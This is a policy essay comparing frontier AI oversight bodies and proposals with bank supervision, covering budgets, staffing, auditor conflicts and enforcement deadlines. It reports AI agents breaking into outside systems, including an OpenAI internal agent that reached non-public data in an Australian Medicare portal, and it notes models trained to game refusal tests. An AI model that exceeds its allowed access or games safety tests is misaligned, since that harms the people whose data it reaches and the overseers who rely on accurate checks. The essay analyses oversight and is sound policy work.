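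Congress has not yet given the centre a firm legal basis. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to write it into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

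Even $100 million would have been only a ceiling, because Congress must still appropriate any money it authorises. Despite the Enron scandal, Congress gave the SEC less than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had authorised. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader law that would set the centre's legal status and preempt many state AI laws. If it passed in that form, states would lose authority over AI developers in exchange for a federal centre that so far has no authority over them.

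### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the strongest federal powers now in use. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

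The FTC may learn more about these incidents than the specialists do, because a company can refuse the testing centre but not a subpoena. But the FTC's main legal tool is a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that ban. It can get an order requiring the company to make changes, and seek fines if the company breaks the order. Its staff of about 1,000 also has to cover everything from mergers to telephone scams.

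The FTC seems willing to investigate, but its position is awkward. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the White House task force on AI, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). One of the task force's purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It also wants voluntary cooperation from the two companies Ferguson is investigating.

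### Europe's powers and Britain's testers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

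The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Not all of them supervise frontier developers, because the office also promotes European AI and helps national authorities apply the rest of the Act. The office is still much better placed than the American centre, and it doesn't depend on companies' goodwill.

The Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use these powers. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into outside systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including models a company is still testing. If they are right, Europe's powers would not cover the testing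 stage, when these agents broke out.

Britain has almost the opposite combination. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department and employs more than 100 technical staff. Companies have let it test models before release, and some have fixed weaknesses it found. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Its access depends partly on companies finding its tests useful, which gives it a reason to hire good people but also to avoid upsetting the companies.

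### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold.

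New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates a permanent office to receive the reports. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which can charge large developers for its costs.

New York has therefore chosen a levy on firms that can't easily switch regulators, as Congress did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The state legislature won't have to find the money each year. The department also has people who can run examinations, though few will have tested an AI model. The office's weak point is its authority, because it will mostly receive documents that the developers write.

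Federal plans for preemption could make both laws short-lived. States have also had trouble staffing simpler AI work. In a survey of 33 states and territories, 56% of the officials in charge of their governments' own use of AI had no dedicated budget and 75% named short staffing as a major problem, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Overseeing a frontier developer is different work, but it would draw on the same small supply of experts.

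### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control:

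1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement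 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

All of this is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty, and no agency can punish a company for missing a date. The companies choose their own auditors, and no rule sets a deadline for the audits or requires auditors to publish their findings. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

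Testing by the American and British government bodies is also voluntary, but companies must comply with the European duties, the two state laws and the FTC's subpoenas. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out might face an FTC case for deceiving its customers, so these promises could have some legal force if the FTC chose to enforce them.

The accord may still do some good. An internal team with access to everything can find problems that no outsider would, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord gives the government less than the SEC got from its voluntary programme for investment banks, whose members had to let examiners inspect their books.

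The task force is temporary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about AI policy. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

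### Next to the developers' money

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned up to $205 billion in capital spending for the year, and Meta up to $145 billion. At $205 billion a year, Alphabet would spend as much as the American centre's yearly budget about every 26 minutes.

The comparison is not very informative, because most of that money buys data centres, which also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software. A regulator doesn't have to build the thing it oversees, just as a bank examiner doesn't need assets as large as a bank's. What developers spend on testing their own models would be a much better yardstick, but they don't publish it in a form outsiders can compare.

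Pay is more informative, because governments and AI developers hire from the same small group of researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, so the stock alone was worth more than seven times the cap. Philippon and Reshef thought a much smaller pay gap was enough to stop financial regulators from keeping skilled staff.

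This comparison also has limits, because stock can lose its value and the average combines famous researchers with ordinary engineers, whose pay differs widely. Some people will accept much lower pay for public work, as the British institute's recruiting shows. But a cap on expert hires, like the one in Obernolte's bill, could matter as much as the total budget if the few people who can run the hardest tests also need special pay.

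### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and somebody had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get into non-public data at one government agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents released in parliament that show the stages of the delay that followed.

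| Period in 2026 | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | At least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 9 |

The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read personal records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The case is therefore a fairly clean test of the reporting system, since nobody was also managing a disaster.

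Australian regulators lacked authority in the second period, because no law required an AI developer to report such an incident. OpenAI therefore decided when and how to report it, and sent an email at 2.42 in the morning to an address meant for tips from the public. The government had chosen to do without such a law when, in its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped earlier proposals for mandatory AI safeguards and relied mostly on existing legislation.

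A reporting law would not have helped much in the first period, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Better internal monitoring, which the accord's first two layers are supposed to provide, could have caught it sooner. A legal deadline might have given OpenAI a reason to look earlier, but only if the law also penalised failing to look.

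Australia was also short of resources, though not mainly money. Pearlman reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that the country's security agencies hadn't detected the intrusion and that the breach exposed a series of gaps in its cyber defences. Staff at Services Australia checked the public inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to find the email. They then spent several days confirming the weakness before the news reached the top of government. A rule about whom to call would have cost very little. The lack of expertise is more worrying, because officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

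The American state laws would probably not have required a report either. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a developer losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Any report would have gone to Californian officials rather than Australian ones.

After the breach, the Australian government was willing to act. In November it announced plans for mandatory reporting and a new regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants "significant penalties", and legislation is due in 2027. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. But the recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting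 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" a mandatory scheme. The review's findings remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the remedies fit what went wrong.

### The case for waiting

Some people think governments should not build much more capacity yet. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors at an industry gathering in San Francisco in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. They have an obvious interest in light regulation, but the arguments for their view don't depend on that interest.

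One argument is that rules written now may target the wrong thing, as the capital rule for mortgage securities did before 2008. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but a model trained with less computing could become just as dangerous if it used better methods. Obernolte admits he is unsure about the right budget, and there is even more reason to be unsure about the right rules. But this argument is mainly about rules. Hiring people to test models commits a government to much less, and what they learn would help it avoid writing a bad rule.

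Oversight can also hold back useful products, as the FDA's slow drug reviews and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly charges did. An agency that had to approve every AI model might delay medical and scientific uses. The two state laws largely avoid this because neither requires approval and both place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This is a much stronger objection to licensing than to disclosure or testing.

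Existing institutions can also do part of the job without a new agency. The FTC is already investigating, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. Courts can force a company to produce documents and pay damages, and judges don't need to predict which risks will matter. Lawsuits work well when an injury has an identifiable victim. They are less useful when a break-in does little damage but reveals a dangerous flaw, because nobody has much to sue for. They also can't fully compensate for a harm larger than the company's assets.

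Waiting also has a drawback, because a regulator can get money faster than it can hire people. After Enron, the SEC struggled to fill its new posts even though it was hiring accountants, who belong to a large and long-established profession. Far fewer people can test a frontier model, and most of them already work for the companies that a regulator would ask them to examine.

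## How AI oversight could be designed

Several detailed proposals for overseeing frontier developers use methods borrowed from finance. Governments have already tried most of these methods on banks, so the proposals can be checked against the results, which include some expensive failures.

### A team for every developer

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. His article, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defines supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials can obtain information that isn't public, and they can use their own judgement about what to do with it. His scheme would work like this:

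1. A law forbids companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision.
2. Each company sends regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results.
3. Supervisors follow up anything that worries them. They can ask for internal documents, question staff at any level and sit in on meetings.
4. They usually begin with informal advice. If they find a serious danger, they can delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

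The legal ban in the first step avoids the main weakness of the SEC's programme for investment banks, which was that firms were free to leave. But a threshold based on computing power, like California's, could miss a dangerous model that falls below it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should instead cover large developers, whatever models they build. This approach is closer to bank supervision, in which examiners look at the whole bank. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, but would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

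Wills's main argument is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules for AI would be right. Supervisors can learn how the companies work, spread good safety practices from one to another, and tighten their demands if the dangers turn out to be real. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he recommends supervision only for industries where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

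The financial record leaves the third condition in doubt. Thrifts around Dallas took more risk when they lost their supervisors, which suggests that close attention works. But the supervisors of Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had both of Wills's powers and still waited too long. Officials with the discretion to act before anyone has written a rule can also choose to do nothing.

Wills accepts that supervisors may defer to companies that pay far higher salaries, or use their powers arbitrarily, and that hackers would want the information supervisors hold. He thinks careful design and good hiring can limit these problems, but the FDIC was unable to hire well for its supervision of Signature Bank.

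Placing supervisors inside a company's offices probably matters less than people expect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the Davis-Besse plant while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. An AI supervisor might need to work on site mainly when examining a model's inner workings, because copying the model to a government computer would give thieves another place to steal it from.

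### What the teams would cost

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staffed this kind of supervision. In 2014 it assigned an average of 12 people directly to each of the largest firms it supervised, with a range from 8 to 21. Some studied the firm's finances, and others its main businesses or the way its managers ran it. An average of nine more people per firm specialised in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, bringing the average total to about 21.

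Slightly smaller teams of 15 to 20 people for each company would be a reasonable starting point for AI. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, so covering all of them would take 90 to 120 people. Nvidia, one of the six, might need a smaller team because it mainly makes chips.

Bank supervision also offers a guide to cost per post. The OCC spent $1.302 billion in fiscal year 2025 and had 3,482 full-time posts, or about $374,000 per post, including offices and computers. Its estimate for 2026 comes to about $435,000 per post because it expected to cut staff faster than spending. The last row of the table is an invented allowance for higher pay and the computing needed to test models.

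| Yearly cost per person | 90 people | 120 people | Average levy on each of six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $374,000 | $34 million | $45 million | $5.6 million to $7.5 million |
| $435,000 | $39 million | $52 million | $6.5 million to $8.7 million |
| $1 million | $90 million | $120 million | $15 million to $20 million |

Even the cheapest version would cost more than three times the American testing centre's $10 million budget. That estimate excludes the lawyers and managers who would support the teams, and hiring one for every two supervisors would raise the cost by half. A $20 million levy would be trivial for Google but would take 4% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales, so the levy should rise with a company's size.

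These amounts are small for the industry as a whole. It is harder to find 120 people who can question a frontier developer's researchers and understand the answers.

### Private regulators and the rating agencies

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would leave much of that hiring to private companies. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate.

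Under their plan, a government decides what regulation should achieve and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company in a given field must hire a licensed regulator, which can write rules, run tests and collect fines. Companies can switch regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

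Their most detailed example is a test of whether terrorists could use a model to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model was safe in this respect. The panel would keep re-examining the testers and make its standard more specific as it learned.

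Private regulators could work in several countries at once, raise money from investors and recruit engineers who would never join a government. Hadfield and Clark add that a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there might be as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market, because each regulator needs several customers. Private regulation looks more promising for self-driving cars or hiring software, which many companies make or use.

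They also point to the credit rating agencies as a warning from 2008. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these grades. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and the SEC began using the grades of approved agencies in its capital rules. Other regulators did the same, so many banks, insurers and pension funds had a legal reason to prefer highly rated securities. Issuers were now paying the agencies for ratings they nearly needed in order to sell their bonds.

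A Wall Street firm with a new mortgage security could hire whichever rating agency offered the higher rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were later downgraded. The fact that firms paid the agencies to rate their securities doesn't fully explain this, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

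Hadfield and Clark note that the rating agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal public oversight. Congress gave the SEC some power over them in 2006, when the housing boom was ending, but barred it from regulating the ratings or the methods behind them.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to license testers and be prepared to revoke their licences. Revoking one would be difficult if all developers relied on the same two or three testers. Hadfield and Clark also want developers to be able to switch testers easily, but this could lead developers to seek out the weakest one, as some banks did with their supervisors.

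A strict minimum standard would prevent such a race if the government could measure results, as it can with road accidents, but it can't do so with rare disasters. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, and a lax one lets it rise to 2%. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is 90% under the strict regulator (0.99¹⁰) and 82% under the lax one (0.98¹⁰). The government could hardly tell them apart by waiting for results, so it would have to check the tests itself, using the kind of experts it had hoped private companies would hire.

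Hadfield and Clark concede that their plan would reduce, but not remove, the need for public money and expertise. They cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed repeated official warnings about the Federal Aviation Administration's weak and underfunded oversight.

The auditors that the six companies promised the White House have the same basic conflict of interest as the rating agencies, because each company chooses and pays its own. A public body could instead choose the auditor and send the company the bill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested something similar on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory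 met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, but auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit face the same temptation to please them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification of AI developers by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. In return, certified developers could not be sued by people harmed when a customer misused their models. This might be easier to pass than a compulsory scheme, but a developer that didn't fear lawsuits could ignore it. It would also weaken the courts' existing role in providing some oversight of AI companies before anyone knew whether the certificates were worth having.

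### Making reluctant supervisors act

Money and expertise don't help if officials won't use them. Congress tried to solve this problem for banks with the 1991 law that never forced anyone to act on Washington Mutual. The law set up a system called prompt corrective action, which ties what regulators must do to a bank's capital. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that the system is meant to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund. The simplified outline below omits the risk-weighted measures that the law also uses.

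| Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | Nothing |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| 2% or less | The regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

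Under this system, officials who would rather wait have little choice but to act, and they can explain that to an angry banker or senator. But the results in the 2008 crisis were disappointing. GAO found in 2011 that every bank that failed after going through the process still cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never triggered the process.

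The main reason is that reported capital falls late in a bank's decline. Reported capital at both SVB and Washington Mutual stayed above the thresholds until they failed. A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to adjust the numbers, as an OTS official did for IndyMac. In March 2024 GAO recommended that Congress consider adding triggers based on unsafe practices, so that regulators would have to act before those practices damaged a bank's capital.

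AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, but a regulator's duty to act can depend instead on how long a problem has lasted. GAO reported that since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action when a bank has repeated a problem or left it uncorrected by the end of an examination cycle. The FDIC planned to expect examiners to take that action, not just consider it. Examiners can apply a rule like this without measuring how dangerous a bank is.

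An AI law could give a supervisor 90 days after a serious finding to confirm that the company had fixed the problem, issue a formal order, or publish a reason for not doing so. At SVB, a 90-day deadline starting from the formal letter about its governance would have fallen on 29 August 2022, more than six months before the bank closed. GAO found that supervisors had known of numerous problems at SVB and Signature as early as 2018 but had not taken enforcement action against either bank.

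Supervisors also need a clear standard to enforce. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concluded that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable rules on bank governance may have delayed stronger action against SVB. If every serious finding triggers a deadline, examiners may start calling their findings minor, so someone outside the team would have to check a sample of its work.

Publishing findings would make inaction more embarrassing. Bank examiners keep their findings secret partly because bad news could start a bank run, but AI developers have no depositors. Some secrecy would still be justified, because a detailed report could show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards, and staff speak more freely in confidence. A supervisor could immediately publish the number and age of each company's unresolved findings, and withhold the details until the company had fixed the problems.

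Regulators rotate staff to keep supervisors from becoming too close to a company. GAO has pressed the FDIC to rotate certain case managers, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The Federal Reserve already limits the heads of its large-bank teams to five years, but Eisenbach and colleagues found that those in New York had stayed only about 2.3 years on average. AI supervisors would need a long time to learn a developer's systems, so a minimum stay could be as important as a maximum.

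When regulators overlap, the second can offer another opinion, but only if it has access to the company. The FDIC wanted to examine Washington Mutual more closely, but the OTS obstructed it. New York's new office, the European Commission and a future federal supervisor could check one another's work on AI if each had its own right to information and its own power to act. However, companies would have to answer some questions several times, and federal preemption could remove the states from the arrangement.

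### Keeping up with the technology

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a working paper in 2026 on what regulators of digital technology can learn from finance. Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, draw on eighteen case studies, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). They identify six difficulties that the two fields share:

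- Regulators know less than the companies they oversee.
- They struggle to recognise risks to the whole system.
- Their rules adapt too slowly.
- The timing of intervention matters, because business practices become harder to change.
- Rules may not achieve what they were meant to.
- Companies operate across borders more easily than regulators do.

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech recommends that governments require disclosure before they need the information, let regulators act on forecasts of harm, and treat products that create the same risk alike, whatever companies call them. He also recommends writing emergency plans in advance, and contrasts the improvised responses to Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank.

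SVB was only a partial success for planning, since officials decided over a weekend to guarantee all its deposits, including uninsured ones. But the advice to plan ahead is sound and takes little effort to follow. Australia lost days after the Medicare breach because OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox.

Stress tests would have been impossible without more data and specialists, but money alone didn't make SVB's supervisors act in time. This financial record supports a weaker claim than Paech and Cohen's conclusion that governing digital technology will take resources on the scale of the financial reforms after 2008.

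The most valuable power for keeping up with AI would be a right to information about unreleased models. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model, so a supervisor who saw only public products would have learned nothing about the model. Wills wants supervisors to know about new abilities before a company announces them, and to see how developers use AI in their own work. A law should spell out this right, because some lawyers already argue that Europe's AI Act exempts models still under test.

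Supervisors will also need to automate part of their work. A proposal published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) divides bank supervision into three levels: software checks routine documents, staff continuously follow a bank's own risk reports, and full examinations concentrate on the largest dangers. An agency overseeing AI could similarly receive automatic alerts from a developer's internal monitoring and send people to investigate the worrying ones.

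S&P Global, whose businesses include a credit rating agency, found that most financial regulators were still at an early stage in using AI, held back by a lack of skills and by old computer systems. Yet their data are easier to process automatically than the records of AI systems. A share trade has a price, a time and a quantity, whereas a record of an AI agent's work may be thousands of lines of text and code. If a supervisor used a developer's own model to read those records, the model might miss faults that it shared with the system it was checking.

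Pay is simpler to address, because Congress could exempt a limited number of AI specialists from the normal federal pay cap. Wills thinks governments can also attract people with the chance to make important decisions. That is a reason to give the supervisor binding powers, since people would find it less attractive to advise companies that can ignore them.

Budgets could grow automatically with the industry. If the levy rose in proportion to developers' spending, and that spending doubled every year, a $50 million budget would reach $400 million in three years, probably far more than the agency could use well. Research on banks suggests that supervising a company twice as big takes less than twice the work. If the budget instead grew by 50% each time spending doubled, it would reach about $169 million over the same period.

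Such a formula would need a legal minimum for both the levy and the staff, because an agency that can set its own levy can otherwise shrink itself, as the OCC's recent history shows. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC reduces semiannual assessment rates* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the OCC cut its general charges by 30% on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22% on assets above that. The OCC had 3,610 full-time posts in 2024 and expected to have 2,767 in 2026, almost a quarter fewer.

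### Where AI differs from banking

Bank supervisors can use the capital ratio as an imperfect measure of safety, but AI supervisors have nothing comparable. Developers and governments run many tests, but they don't agree on how to combine the results to judge whether a model is safe enough. Tarullo notes that even in banking, Congress never said how safe supervision should make banks, so people can blame almost any failure partly on the supervisors. A new AI agency would have the same problem unless legislators told it which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept.

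Paech thinks agreement will be harder than it was in finance. After 2008, financial regulators could at least agree on wanting stability, while governments have conflicting aims for digital technology, including privacy, competition and free expression. A frontier AI supervisor could avoid many of these conflicts by dealing only with the most serious dangers, as Wills recommends. It would then have to resist taking on other complaints about AI.

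Because there are few frontier developers, the agency could afford a team for each one, but it would also depend more on each company. If six companies shared the levy equally, each would provide about 17% of the agency's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided at the OTS. If there were only one American regulator, the companies couldn't threaten to switch to another, but they could threaten to move some work abroad. Supervisors would also have few other potential employers in their field. And economists couldn't measure whether supervision worked by comparing hundreds of firms, as they have done with banks.

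AI systems also change faster than banks. The FDIC allowed about 105 days for a review at Signature Bank, and a developer might replace a model in that time. Yearly examinations would often describe systems that customers no longer used. That favours continuous access to information and short reviews, even if the reviews are less thorough.

The most important difference from banking may be that some harm from AI could be irreversible. Deposit insurance repays savers after a bank fails, and a government can put new capital into a bank. American examiners also learned much from watching hundreds of banks fail in the 1980s. Nobody can repay the victims of an engineered epidemic in the same way, and supervisors can't plan to learn from a series of epidemics. This is the best argument for letting supervisors delay the release of a dangerous model.

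An agency could demand very strong evidence of safety for the few AI abilities that might cause mass deaths, and leave ordinary errors to customers, courts and existing regulators. That danger doesn't justify delaying every model, just as the cost of bank failures doesn't justify stopping banks from taking any risk.

### Paying to enforce the wrong rules

A well-funded agency can do harm by enforcing bad rules, such as the pre-2008 capital rules that favoured mortgage securities. Strong enforcement can make a mistaken rule more harmful because every firm has to follow it, including those that could have ignored a weak regulator.

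Some existing AI rules could go wrong in this way. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. These thresholds are easy to enforce, but a model could meet them while answering 25 of the 500 forbidden questions, and one of those answers might help an attacker. Developers could also train a model to pass the test without making it safer in other situations.

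Wills's supervisors could avoid this by relying more on judgement than on fixed numbers. But bank supervisors often failed to use their judgement, and a law that left everything to discretion would repeat that mistake. Legislators could instead write into law the parts that don't depend on the technology, such as access to information and the deadline for responding to a serious finding, and let supervisors choose the remedy.

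Expert staff are also more likely to notice when a rule is wrong. Bear Stearns ran a tougher liquidity test than the SEC's, and a supervisor with the time and knowledge to ask why could have learned what was wrong with the official test.
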